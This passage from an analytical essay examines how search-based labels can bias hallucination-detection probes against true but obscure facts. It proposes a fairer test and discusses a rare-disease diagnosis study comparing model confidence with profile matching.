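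This labelling could make a confidence estimate too low. In the earlier example of an obscure subject, 80 of 100 claims are true, but the search supports only 48. The other 52 would be labelled hallucinated, although 32 of them are true. A probe calibrated to these labels would give the claims an average probability of 48%. If a developer used that figure as the starting probability and applied the formula for an empty search, the result would be 35%, although 70% of the unsettled claims are true. The estimate would be too low because missing pages would have reduced it twice, once through the training labels and once through the search result.

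Obeso and colleagues did not measure this effect, and their checks on the labels could easily have missed it. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels but also used web search, so the annotator and Claude could have missed the same facts. In another check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia text. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Wikipedia's facts are easy to find, as the researchers acknowledge, so Claude could wrongly flag a much higher share of true details about obscure subjects.

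The probes learned more than what a search tool fails to find. On mathematics problems, where the labels were based on the correct answer and not on a search, the best probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.88 and semantic entropy scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. On long factual answers, the probe's lead was larger, at 0.90 to 0.71, but those labels came from the same search procedure as its training labels, so some of that lead may come from predicting what Claude would fail to find.

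Probes also worked almost as well on text from other models, typically losing 0.02 to 0.04. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect general features of factual text. Those features could include kinds of detail that tend to be false or kinds that tend to be hard to trace, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

The same problem affects any method that adjusts a model's stated confidence to match search-based labels, and it affects some evaluations too. Vazhentsev and colleagues' labels for WildHallucinations came from checking claims against collected web evidence, so a signal would lose points for correctly giving high confidence to an untraceable fact. Leaving *insufficient* claims out of the training labels would remove the direct error, but the probe would then be trained only on well-documented claims. Labels from archives or specialist databases would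 be better, though they take more work to collect.

### A fair test

A fair test would use claims about obscure facts that can be checked against offline records, such as a county's apprenticeship registers. For each true claim, the researchers would write a false version that changed only the year or trade, so that the style would not reveal which was true. They would then score search alone, the model's confidence alone and the two combined on every claim, and report separate results for the claims where search found nothing.

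Some of the records should have appeared in print or online at some time, because a model cannot have learned from records that nobody published. Unpublished records would serve as a control. A model should be unable to tell true claims about them from false ones, so any high confidence would be misplaced.

The closest study, *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), tested language models on medical diagnosis, using published records of patients whose diagnoses doctors had confirmed. The models read a list of each patient's symptoms and named up to five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. A separate program compared the symptoms with curated profiles of 8,553 diseases. The table shows how often the first suggestion was right.

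| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Matching against disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The small models failed on ultra-rare diseases when answering from memory, while profile matching lost much less accuracy. Good calibration could not have made the small models reliable. If a model is right in a share *p* of cases and answers only a share *c* of them, its accuracy on those answers cannot exceed *p* / *c*. With *p* at 4.6% and *c* at 10%, accuracy would be only 46% even if the model's confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

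When two of the small models answered only the 16% of ultra-rare cases they were most confident about, they were right 16% to 18% of the time. Profile matching was right in 74% to 81% of its most confident tenth. The comparison is not exact because the shares answered differ, but the gap is large. Combining the two signals did no better than profile matching alone. But for the larger DeepSeek models, the model's own confidence selected cases about as well as profile matching did, which suggests that the objection about rare facts weakens as models improve.

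The study does not show how the two signals would compare on the open web. Curated profiles are far more complete than search results for an obscure architect, and some people had prepared both the profiles and the patient records. Under a stricter control for this overlap, profile matching was right in only 5.2% of ultra-rare cases. The correct disease was always among the profiles, so the study did not test the equivalent of an empty search.

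Jiang and colleagues tested that situation separately by deleting relevant abstracts from a collection of scientific papers. The gap between a search program's top two scores was better than the top score alone at showing whether the top-ranked abstract was relevant (0.84 against 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing). But the gap was the worst of three signals for telling whether any relevant abstract remained. Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever affects both, including a poor fit with the claim. A checker would therefore need one signal to tell whether its best page is relevant and another to tell whether its search has found nothing relevant.
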